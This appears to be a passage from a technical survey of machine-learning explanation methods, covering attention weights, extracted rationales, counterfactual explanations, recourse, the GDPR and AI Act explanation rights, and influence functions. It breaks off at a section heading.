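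### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both ideas on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and question answering. Most of their results are for recurrent encoders that read text in both directions.

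They compared rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and the input gradient was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, and no dataset's average exceeded 0.47. Attention agreed no better with the effect of removing one word at a time. With an encoder that treated each word separately, the average τ between attention and the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, as the "dull film" example suggests.

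A long text contains many irrelevant words, which are ranked more or less randomly, and this lowers Kendall's τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but noted that gradients and removal scores generally agreed much better with each other than with attention, although the same noise should have affected them too.

In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace also kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The main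 exception was a model that detected diabetes in discharge summaries. When it predicted diabetes, changing the weights often changed the answer, probably because a few words were decisive.

These results show that an attention heat map often fails to identify words that the output depends on. The alternative weights may not be equally good explanations, however, because the model might never produce them itself. Jain and Wallace conceded this, and also that gradients are not a ground truth.

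### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test to attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the attention layer's own inputs, regardless of how the encoder had transformed the words beforehand. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers predicted the topics of Yahoo Answers questions and the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

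Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were nearly equal. But the effect was often tiny. In models that applied attention to sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision in about 8% to 12% of documents where removing a random one did not. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed it. This is partly because several sentences may each show that a question is about sport, so removing one leaves the others (the "1 OR 1" problem).

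Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed, then compared the result with other removal orders. The attention order usually changed the decision sooner than a random order, but ranking items by the gradient with respect to their attention weights worked better. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Some models' decisions didn't change until nearly all the items had been removed. Models without an encoder required far fewer removals, and for them the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

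Attention thus gives some indication of importance, but a noisy one. The tests covered only text classification and the last attention layer, so they don't show how attention behaves in translation or in transformers, which have many attention layers.

### The reply: alternatives must come from a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. Film reviews average 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests and ran each on six of the classification datasets or a subset of those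 six.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) first tested whether the models needed attention by giving every word equal weight. On the two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets. On the diabetes dataset, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then retrained the model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention normally varies. It varied little for short film-review sentences, but for patients without diabetes it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.

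For a fairer adversary, they trained a whole new model to minimise

(difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention weights)

where both differences are measured from the original model. Such models exist. On IMDb film reviews, one had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.693. On most datasets, however, pushing the weights further apart made the predictions diverge, and Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how easy it was to change one without the other.

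The remaining test used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Original model's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
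| IMDb film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights carry information about which words matter for the task, since a different, simple network could use them. That doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. The IMDb adversary predicted just as well while emphasising words that were of little use to the simple network.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) and "Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models can be trained to produce misleading attention weights, and warned researchers against treating attention as the only true explanation of a prediction.

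### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that many papers had conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model made its prediction. They considered a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case, for example when a judge believes it shows why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

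The fact that an explanation helps people is not evidence that it is faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also identified an assumption behind the trained adversary, that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. If that is false, the original model and the adversary may each have attention weights that are faithful to their own computation. Jacovi and Goldberg expected counterexamples to be found for every method, and wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or input instead of declaring whole methods unfaithful.

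### Extracted rationales

A model can also be built so that it sees only the words it offers as its explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. One, the selector, reads the whole text and picks out some words, called the rationale. The other, the predictor, receives only those words. If zₜ is 1 when the selector keeps word t and 0 otherwise, training minimises the expected value of

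‖prediction − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where y is the correct answer. The λ₁ term penalises long rationales and the λ₂ term penalises scattered ones. Three consecutive words from the middle of a review cost 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while three separate words cost 3λ₁ + 6λ₂. Keeping a word is a yes-or-no choice with no gradient, so the method samples selections and makes the cheaper ones more likely. Nobody has to mark the important words in the training data.

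Lei and colleagues used beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. People had labelled the sentences of 994 reviews by topic, so the researchers could check whether the selected words came from sentences on the right topic. Every method in the table selected about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
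|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

Reviewers who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste too, so the selector could pick a remark about taste as the rationale for a smell rating. To make this less likely, Lei and colleagues trained on reviews chosen to weaken such correlations.

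The design guarantees that the predictor used only the words in the rationale. But the percentages measure agreement with people's labels, which is closer to plausibility. The rationale also doesn't show why the selector chose those words or how the predictor combined them.

### When the selector encodes the answer

The guarantee has the same loophole as L2X, whose selector could encode a digit in the position of one pixel. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example for text. A selector that has already classified each review could keep the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would then classify every review correctly, even though the rationales would be meaningless.

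When rationales for beer reviews had to be very short, Lei and colleagues' model often selected colours, such as "dark-brown" or "yellow". Most descriptions of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a good rating and others a bad one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text.

The proposed remedy adds a third network that predicts the answer from the words the selector leaves out. Training rewards the selector when this network does worse than the predictor, which discourages the selector from omitting the real evidence. On the colour task, accuracy rose to 80.4% and the rationales included phrases such as "huge tan" and "thick lacing", which describe the foam.

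A selector that received a predicted label as an extra input showed the problem more clearly. The predictor was right 87.0% of the time on a balanced set of reviews when it used this selector's rationales, but another network reached 85.8% using the discarded words. Adding the opponent reduced these figures to 85.3% and 73.6%. Predictions from the discarded words were still far better than chance, so the rationales remained incomplete. Two human judges who saw only the discarded words guessed the rating correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for words discarded by the original method.

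### Explanations in sentences

Highlighting words doesn't show how they relate to each other. If a model highlights "woman" and "person", a reader can't tell whether it has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds explanations written as sentences to SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For a pair in which one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other an adult walking away empty-handed, one annotator explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

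The first model in "e-SNLI: Natural Language Inference with Natural Language Explanations" (2018) predicted a label for a pair of sentences and then generated an explanation for it. Its accuracy was 83.96%, practically the same as without explanations. But when the researchers read its output for 100 pairs, only about 35% of the explanations that accompanied correct labels were correct. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, the model still labelled 57% of pairs correctly, but under 2% of the explanations checked were correct. The labels evidently didn't depend on the explanations, and better writing would have made the explanations more plausible without changing that.

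Camburu and colleagues also reversed the order, so that one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from the explanation alone. With attention added, 64% of explanations were correct, and accuracy fell only to 81.71%. In this setup the label depends on the explanation, but perhaps not on its meaning, because the wording often reveals the label. For example, "just because … doesn't mean …" signals a pair with no clear relation. A badly reasoned explanation can therefore still produce the right label, much as a colour word could in the beer reviews.

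### Attention and written reasoning since 2025

Some researchers still offer attention as an explanation, but they also test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to show which sentences of a legal case led to a prediction, and tests this by removing the sentences with the highest weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a move from reading attention patterns to changing attention heads and observing the effect.

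*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows why attention patterns alone are not enough to explain a model's output. It examined a language model that had been instructed not to use a particular word. On prompts that strongly favored that word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it didn't. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Attention shows where information can flow from, but the weights were nearly the same whether the model followed the instruction or not.

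*Order in the Court* (2021) recounts that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone needed attention as an explanation when gradients and similar measures existed. *ICE* (2026) complicates that argument. It tested attention and gradient attributions in seven language models. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that deleted words, the attributions had win rates below 50%, which it calls anti-faithful. Most of these failures came from gradients, which often gave the highest scores to minor words at the start of a sentence. The 2019 case against attention rested partly on its low agreement with gradients, which is therefore weak evidence in models like these. Attention's results were also uneven, with win rates of 44.0% for GPT-2 on film reviews and 86.4% for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI.

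*ICE* found no correlation on e-SNLI between the faithfulness of attributions and how well they matched people's highlights. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the plausibility and faithfulness of written explanations, but its sample of models was small.

Language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer. This resembles Camburu and colleagues' reversed design, except that the model can still read the question when it answers, so the answer may not depend on that reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the faithfulness of such reasoning as an open problem, because researchers can't observe the decision process directly and their indirect tests rest on different assumptions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large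 Language Models* (2025) trains models on one-word explanations that match their behaviour better than their original explanations did. These training examples are still approximations, because no set of explanations is known to be fully faithful.

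## Counterfactual explanations and the law on automated decisions

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision, whereas attributions and heat maps describe what contributed to the decision. For example, a rejected borrower who earns £30,000 might be told that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such statements after automated decisions, favourable or not, to help them understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time. These explanations don't require the lender to publish the model or the person to understand it. They also suit the way people ask for explanations. In a 2017 review of social-science research, Miller found that people usually want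 to know why one thing happened rather than another.

### Finding the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model f fixed and search for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term measures how far the output is from its target, and the second how much the input has changed. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The distance is

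d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median gap between people's values and the median value. For incomes of 20, 30, 35, 45 and 90 thousand, the median is 35, the gaps are 15, 5, 0, 10 and 55, and the MAD is 10. It would still be 10 if the richest person earned 900 thousand. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less if the feature varies widely. Using absolute differences instead of squares favours solutions that change only a few features.

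Suppose a lender requires a score of at least 3, where

score = 0.1 × income in thousands − number of missed payments

An applicant with an income of 35 and one missed payment scores 2.5. Either of two changes would be enough.

| Change | New score | Distance if the MADs are 10 and 1 | Distance if the MADs are 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 35 to 40 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Missed payments fall from 1 to 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

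With MADs of 10 for income and 1 for missed payments, the method returns the income change. If the lender's applicants had more similar incomes, with a MAD of 4, the method would return the missed-payment change for the same applicant and the same model. If more than half of the applicants had no missed payments, that feature's MAD would be zero and the formula would need adjusting.

### Law students and diabetes patients

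Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for the smallest changes to a student's data that would produce an average prediction. At first the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0, which were meaningless because the data coded race as 0 or 1. The researchers therefore ran the search once with race fixed at each value and kept the result closer to the student's original data. The table shows the results for a black student with a below-average prediction.

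| Distance used | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original values) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

Without scaling, the search tended to change the grade average, because grades span a much smaller range than exam scores. It produced an average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. The version scaled by median absolute deviation (MAD) did not change the grade average.

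All three versions changed the student's race, which is direct evidence that the network's prediction depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that omits race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They consider statistics on many decisions a better way to find systematic bias.

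A second network estimated diabetes risk from eight measurements. For one woman, the counterfactual was that her risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test were 154.3. This describes how the network's score depends on insulin, but she cannot simply choose her test result. The method also does not model causes, so changing her insulin level might not change her actual risk.

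For images, the same search produces adversarial examples, which are close to the original image but not quite like any real photograph. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought counterfactuals for images would be unreliable until researchers could better describe what real images have in common.

### Contrastive explanations

*Explanations Based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar et al., 2018) introduced the contrastive explanation method (CEM), which identifies both what an input contains and what it lacks. In the paper's example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of chills and phlegm points to flu.

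CEM calls a minimal part of the input that is enough for the model's answer a pertinent positive. This resembles an anchor, but an anchor has to work when the rest of the input varies, while a pertinent positive only has to work when the rest is blank. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the answer, such as the strokes that turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. To find a pertinent negative δ, CEM minimises

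c · max(s − r, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

where s is the original class's score for the altered input x + δ, and r is the highest score of any other class. The first term falls until another class leads by κ, and the next two keep the addition small. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct realistic inputs. It reconstructs unrealistic inputs badly, so the last term discourages additions that merely fool the classifier. How well this works depends on the autoencoder, which may also reconstruct some unrealistic inputs well.

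### Recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu were more concerned with whether people could act on an explanation. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), they defined recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features under their control. Their method needs a list of which features can change, in which direction and by how much. For example, a person can gain a degree but not lose one, and can't become younger. An integer-programming solver then finds the easiest permitted change that would alter a linear model's decision.

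The solver can also prove that no such change exists. If our applicant can't erase the missed payment and can't realistically earn more than 38 thousand, the best achievable score is 2.8, so the applicant has no recourse. A lender or regulator can run this check on everyone the model refuses and compare how many people in each group have no way to qualify. An ordinary counterfactual search can't prove that no change exists, because it may have missed one. The guarantee covers linear models and holds only if the list of permitted changes is accurate.

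### Sets of counterfactuals

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2019, returns several options at once. It chooses k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The determinant, det(K), is larger when the counterfactuals are more varied. If two counterfactuals are identical, every entry of K is 1 and the determinant is 0. The two options in the loan example differ by 5 thousand in income and one missed payment. With MADs of 10 and 1, the distance between them is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The off-diagonal entries are then 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the determinant is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

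DiCE also replaces the squared loss of Wachter and colleagues, which is lowest at a score of exactly 3 and so penalises the 3.5 that the applicant would get without the missed payment. DiCE's loss drops to zero once the output is safely on the desired side of the threshold. Users can also hold constant any features that can't change. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, classify DiCE as model-agnostic and CEM as model-specific.

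### Objections and replies

Many counterfactuals exist for any decision, so somebody has to choose which to report. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of 30 and no missed payments would also qualify, despite earning less. A lender could pick the least embarrassing explanation without saying anything false. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that a single counterfactual can be too narrow and recommended giving several. This helps, but a set of three can still leave out race, and a long list loses the simplicity that made the idea attractive.

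Some counterfactuals are impossible to act on, such as "You would have been accepted if you were white." Ustun and colleagues' constraints and DiCE's fixed features remove them. That is sensible if the aim is to give advice, but it's a mistake if the aim is to contest the decision, because such a counterfactual may be the most important thing a rejected applicant could learn.

Changing one feature can also change others. An applicant who changes jobs to earn 40 thousand starts again with zero years at the new employer, and a model that counts those years may still refuse the loan. Wachter and colleagues treated features as independent and defended this on two grounds. One use of a counterfactual is to find mistakes in a person's file, and a clerk who mistypes an income doesn't alter the job history. They also doubted that organisations could build accurate causal models and explain them to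 the public. The first argument works for correcting records but not for advising someone on whether to change jobs. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed in 2020 to search for actions instead of feature values, and to compute each action's knock-on effects with a causal model. That gives better advice if the causal model is right, but the doubts about building and explaining such models still apply.

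An applicant who follows the explanation exactly may still be rejected. Suppose the lender retrains its model while the applicant is finding a better-paid job, and the required score rises to 3.2. An income of 40 and one missed payment still score only 3.0. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) designed a method to find changes that would still work if the model shifted in a range of plausible ways. Here it might suggest an income of 42, which is harder to reach and may prove unnecessary. A lender could instead promise to honour its explanations for a fixed period, but it would then have to approve some people whom its newer model classifies as bad risks.

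A counterfactual also reveals little about other cases. Günther and colleagues proved that counterfactuals are uninformative, in the sense they applied to SHAP, if the model could be any differentiable function. Someone who learns that an income of 40 thousand would be enough can't be sure that 41 thousand would be, because the model might reverse its decision between them. Counterfactuals become informative if the user knows a limit on how fast the model's output can change. A lender could therefore make a counterfactual more useful by guaranteeing, for example, that a higher income never lowers the score.

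Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by running the model once on the altered input. This is the main advantage of counterfactuals over a surrogate such as LIME's, which only approximates the model. A true counterfactual can still be unhelpful or selective.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

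Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation to give a person information when it collects data from them (Article 13), normally within a month if the data came from elsewhere (Article 14), and whenever the person asks (Article 15). For decisions covered by Article 22, this must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding.

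In 2016, Goodman and Flaxman argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that Recital 71, which mentions the right, was not binding, and that legislators had dropped the right from the binding text during drafting. They read Articles 13 to 15 as requiring only a general description of how a system works, not reasons for a particular decision. The right would also have been narrow, because it would have covered only "solely" automated decisions, which exclude those in which a person plays a meaningful part.

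The disagreement was about the word "meaningful". Selbst and Powles argued, also in 2017, that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and therefore enough for that person to exercise rights such as contesting the decision. Wachter and colleagues thought a general overview would satisfy Articles 13 and 14, and noted that lawyers expected organisations to provide it in ordinary privacy notices. They proposed counterfactuals partly to avoid this dispute, because organisations could provide them voluntarily without revealing trade secrets.

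### The 2025 judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment had worked, and Dun & Bradstreet withheld details, claiming they were trade secrets.

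The court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of both how the automated process works and the result it reached for them. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It left the Austrian court to decide what was sufficient in this case.

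A company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming that the information contains trade secrets. It must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

The judgment supports Goodman and Flaxman's view that the right exists, and Wachter and colleagues' view of what a useful explanation might look like. The right still covers only solely automated decisions, although the court had ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. It's uncertain how much an explanation helps people challenge a decision. Günther and colleagues cite 2026 work by Freiesleben and colleagues, who concluded that post-hoc explanations aren't enough for this.

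### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

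Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant refused by a bank employee who had consulted a score. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the 2025 judgment expanded what the GDPR provides. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of this overlap and because it covers only high-risk systems.

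The starting date of Article 86 of the EU AI Act is hard to determine. Article 113 sets the Act's dates and makes no exception for Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But in July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. One reason was that European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, notes that the amendments leave unchanged any date they don't specifically address.

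The right probably has little effect before December 2027, because until then no rule in force makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk, though one could argue that the listing alone is enough for the right to apply already. Even after that date, many people may be unable to use it. Under the 2026 regulation, the Act will generally apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use only if the systems' design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps its existing credit-scoring system largely unchanged could therefore remain outside Article 86 indefinitely. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

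## Explaining with training examples: influence functions and prototypes

Unlike a counterfactual explanation, which changes the input, an influence function estimates how the model's prediction for the same input would differ if one training example had been missing. For a refused borrower, the explanation might be a handful of past loans that made the model more likely to refuse. Leave-one-out retraining finds these examples directly by deleting each example in turn, retraining the model and comparing the results, but a million examples would need a million training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoided the retraining by adapting a technique that statisticians had developed for small linear models in the 1970s and 1980s.

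### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples,

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

where L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Suppose one example z gets a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ). The best parameters then move by some small amount Δ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

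∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The gradient of R was zero at θ̂, and after the move it is about HΔ. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Ignoring the tiny terms that multiply ε by Δ leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The loss on a test case changes by roughly its own gradient times Δ. Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the estimated change in test loss is

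(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If the result is positive, the model would do worse on the test case without z, so z was helpful. If it is negative, z was harmful.

A simple example is a model with a single parameter θ, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. The mean minimises the average of ½(z − θ)². The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature H is 1. The estimated effect of deleting the 10 is therefore −6/4 = −1.5, but the mean of the other three numbers is 2, so the true effect is −2. The estimate differs because it ignores that deleting the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives exactly −2. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true effect, so the error is very small in a large dataset.

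Estimating the change in test loss from the change in parameters adds a second approximation. For a test value of 5, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is −1, so the formula predicts a rise of 1.5. The loss actually rises by 4, to 4.5, because it curves upwards as the mean moves away from the test value.

The Hessian makes influence different from similarity. When Koh and Liang left it out of the formula for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7. With the Hessian included, many of the training 7s were harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

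### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

For a network with p parameters, the Hessian H has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang never build H. For each test case, they compute the vector s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once, then multiply s by the gradient of every training example.

They find s using only products of H with a vector, each of which costs about as much as a gradient. One procedure, conjugate gradients, finds s by minimising a quadratic function. A faster one uses the series

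H⁻¹v = v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …

and estimates H at each step from a single random training example. If H were the number 0.5, the series would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2, or 1/0.5. On a set of 55,000 digits, ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang therefore add a small constant λ, called a damping term, to the diagonal of H to make it invertible.

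### Retraining, debugging and wrong labels

For a logistic regression on the digits, the estimates closely matched the changes in loss after retraining. For a convolutional network whose training had not converged, the correlation was 0.86. That network had only 2,616 parameters, and the comparison covered only the 100 most influential training images.

Koh and Liang also deliberately created a mismatch between training and test data. They trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so three of the four who remained had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its weights didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking children. But for one misclassified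 child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

To test whether influence functions could help find wrong labels, Koh and Liang (2017) flipped the labels of 10% of the training emails in a spam dataset. They then ranked each email by its estimated influence on the model's loss on that same email. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

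Influential training examples can also be unexpected. Some of the training images that most helped an Inception network classify one photograph of a fish were of dogs. An attacker can use the same formula to work out how to alter training data. Koh and Liang attacked test images one at a time, imperceptibly changing one training image for each, and reversed the network's answer on 57% of the test images it had classified correctly. They retrained only the network's top layer, so the result may not carry over to networks trained from scratch.

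### Poor estimates in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison with retraining, using larger networks. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and checked whether measuring influence by retraining gave the same order. The table gives the rank correlations (1 means identical order) for the test image with the highest loss and for one with median loss.

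| Network | MNIST digits, highest loss | MNIST digits, median loss | CIFAR-10 photographs, highest loss | CIFAR-10 photographs, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

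The networks in the table used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without it, every correlation for the highest-loss digit fell, but three of the five networks did better on the highest-loss photograph. Even in the small network, the estimates were good only for the most influential images and much worse for those with low scores.

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was a poor standard for comparison. Two more passes through the full training set, with nothing deleted, changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. Removing one image out of 1.2 million would probably have a much smaller effect, so the retrained models may have differed mainly because they had trained for longer.

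### A different question from retraining

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the disagreement between influence functions and retraining to five sources. Retraining usually starts from random weights, while an influence function starts from the trained ones. Damping keeps the new weights close to the old. If the network had not finished learning, retraining also continues to improve it, whichever example is removed. The other two sources are calculation errors from treating a curved response as a straight line and from approximating H⁻¹. In the paper's experiments, the first three sources accounted for most of the disagreement.

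Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained weights θˢ, it minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where D measures how far the network's output for a training example has moved from its original output. The PBRF shows how the network would change if it had to do worse on z while keeping its other predictions and its weights nearly the same.

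For five networks trained on digits, the correlation between influence estimates and the effect of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlation with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF and not, as people had assumed, the effect of retraining.

This defence works for finding mislabelled data, where a user needs only a list of examples worth checking. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model would have given the same answer if it had never seen a particular book, because the PBRF was not designed to predict the results of retraining.

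### Representer points and deep k-nearest neighbours

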